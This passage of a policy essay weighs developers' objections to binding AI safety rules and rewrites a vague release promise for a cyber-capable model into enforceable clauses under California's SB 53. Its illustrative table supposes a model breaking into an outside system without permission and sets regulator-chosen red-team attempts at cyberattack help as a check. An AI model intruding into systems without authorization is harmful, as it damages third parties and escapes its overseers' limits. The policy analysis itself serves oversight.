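Developers' first objection is that a company that stops alone loses customers while the danger remains. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. Williams and Freund accept the reason but point out that it is also an argument for regulation, which they think Anthropic should have pushed for harder.

A rule that binds every developer can also work with much smaller penalties. Suppose a 60-day pause costs a developer $300 million if it stops alone, mostly because customers switch to a rival, but only $50 million if its rivals must stop too. If a developer that skips the pause has a 60% chance of being punished, the penalty needed to deter it is more than $500 million when it would pause alone and more than about $83 million when its rivals must pause too.

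Rivals could also sign an agreement that takes effect only when all of them have joined, so nobody has to go first. Under its present policy, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. That helps if one company moves first, but if every company has the same policy, they may all wait. Competitors that agree to hold back products may violate competition law, so a government would probably have to approve the agreement or write the rule itself. Foreign developers are harder to bind, though New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, wherever its developer is based.

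The second objection is that the tests are too immature to decide whether a company may sell its product. Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed some thresholds, and Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can lock in rules that do not work. This is a good argument against writing a particular capability score into a statute, but a weaker one against rules based on observable events, such as a break-in, a failed safeguard or an unmonitored training run. Lawmakers can also decide who bears the uncertainty. If an inconclusive test keeps a model limited to its first few hundred users, the developer has a reason to pay for a better test.

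Developers also say that openness would help competitors and criminals. Some secrets do deserve protection, since attackers could use a published list of ways around a safeguard. SB 53 lets developers black out such material if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. An auditor or regulator can still read material withheld from the public, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to let only the developer see the evidence, though it is a good reason to limit who else does.

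### Rewriting a vague release promise

OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The rewritten promise below is for a model that is good at breaking into computers and runs on the developer's own machines. The numbers are illustrative. The right-hand column applies if the developer has put the clause into its framework under SB 53.

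| Binding version | Would current law enforce it? |
|---|---|
| For the first 60 days, the developer shall give access to at most 500 organizations whose identity it has checked. | Yes. California could seek up to $1 million for a violation. |
| Before wider release and every month afterwards, an evaluator chosen by the regulator shall make 1,000 attempts to get the model's help with a cyberattack, and shall publish the number that succeed. | Partly. California could penalize a developer that shut the evaluator out, but SB 53 gives no regulator the power to choose one. |
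| If more than five attempts succeed, or if the model breaks into an outside system without permission, the developer shall return to the first 500 organizations within 24 hours. | Partly. California could seek a penalty but has no power under SB 53 to restrict the model. The European Commission could ask for a restriction if the model broke the AI Act or posed a serious systemic risk. |
| Wider access shall end after six months unless the evaluator confirms in writing that the safeguards work. | Only as a promise. SB 53 does not make access depend on anyone's approval. |
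| The developer shall carry $1 billion of insurance for damage the model does to others. | Only as a promise. California could penalize a developer without a policy, but SB 53 gives victims no right to compensation. |
| The developer may tighten this clause at once. It may loosen it only after 90 days' public notice. | Yes, up to a point. Skipping the notice would itself break the framework, but the penalty is again at most $1 million. |
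| Anyone the model harms may ask a court to enforce this clause. | No. Only the Attorney General can enforce the framework. |

Pachocki wants limits like these to be mandatory, and the table shows why a voluntary clause is not enough. A developer that adopts the clause takes on legal risks that its rivals avoid by keeping their frameworks vague. The developer can also delete the clause after giving 90 days' notice.

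The limit of five successes allows for some luck. If the safeguards fail in 0.2% of attempts, the evaluator would expect two successes in 1,000 attempts and has about a 2% chance of seeing more than five. If the safeguards weaken so that 1% of attempts succeed, the test will exceed the limit about 93% of the time. But with monthly tests, a developer whose safeguards stay at the 0.2% failure rate still has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

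A developer might reasonably object to losing most of its customers that often. The evaluator could repeat a failed test within the 24 hours and restrict the model only if it fails again. Good safeguards would fail both tests by chance only about once in 3,600 months, while the weakened ones would fail both about 87% of the time. This assumes the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would try, so the evaluator would have to keep updating the attempts as attackers find new methods.
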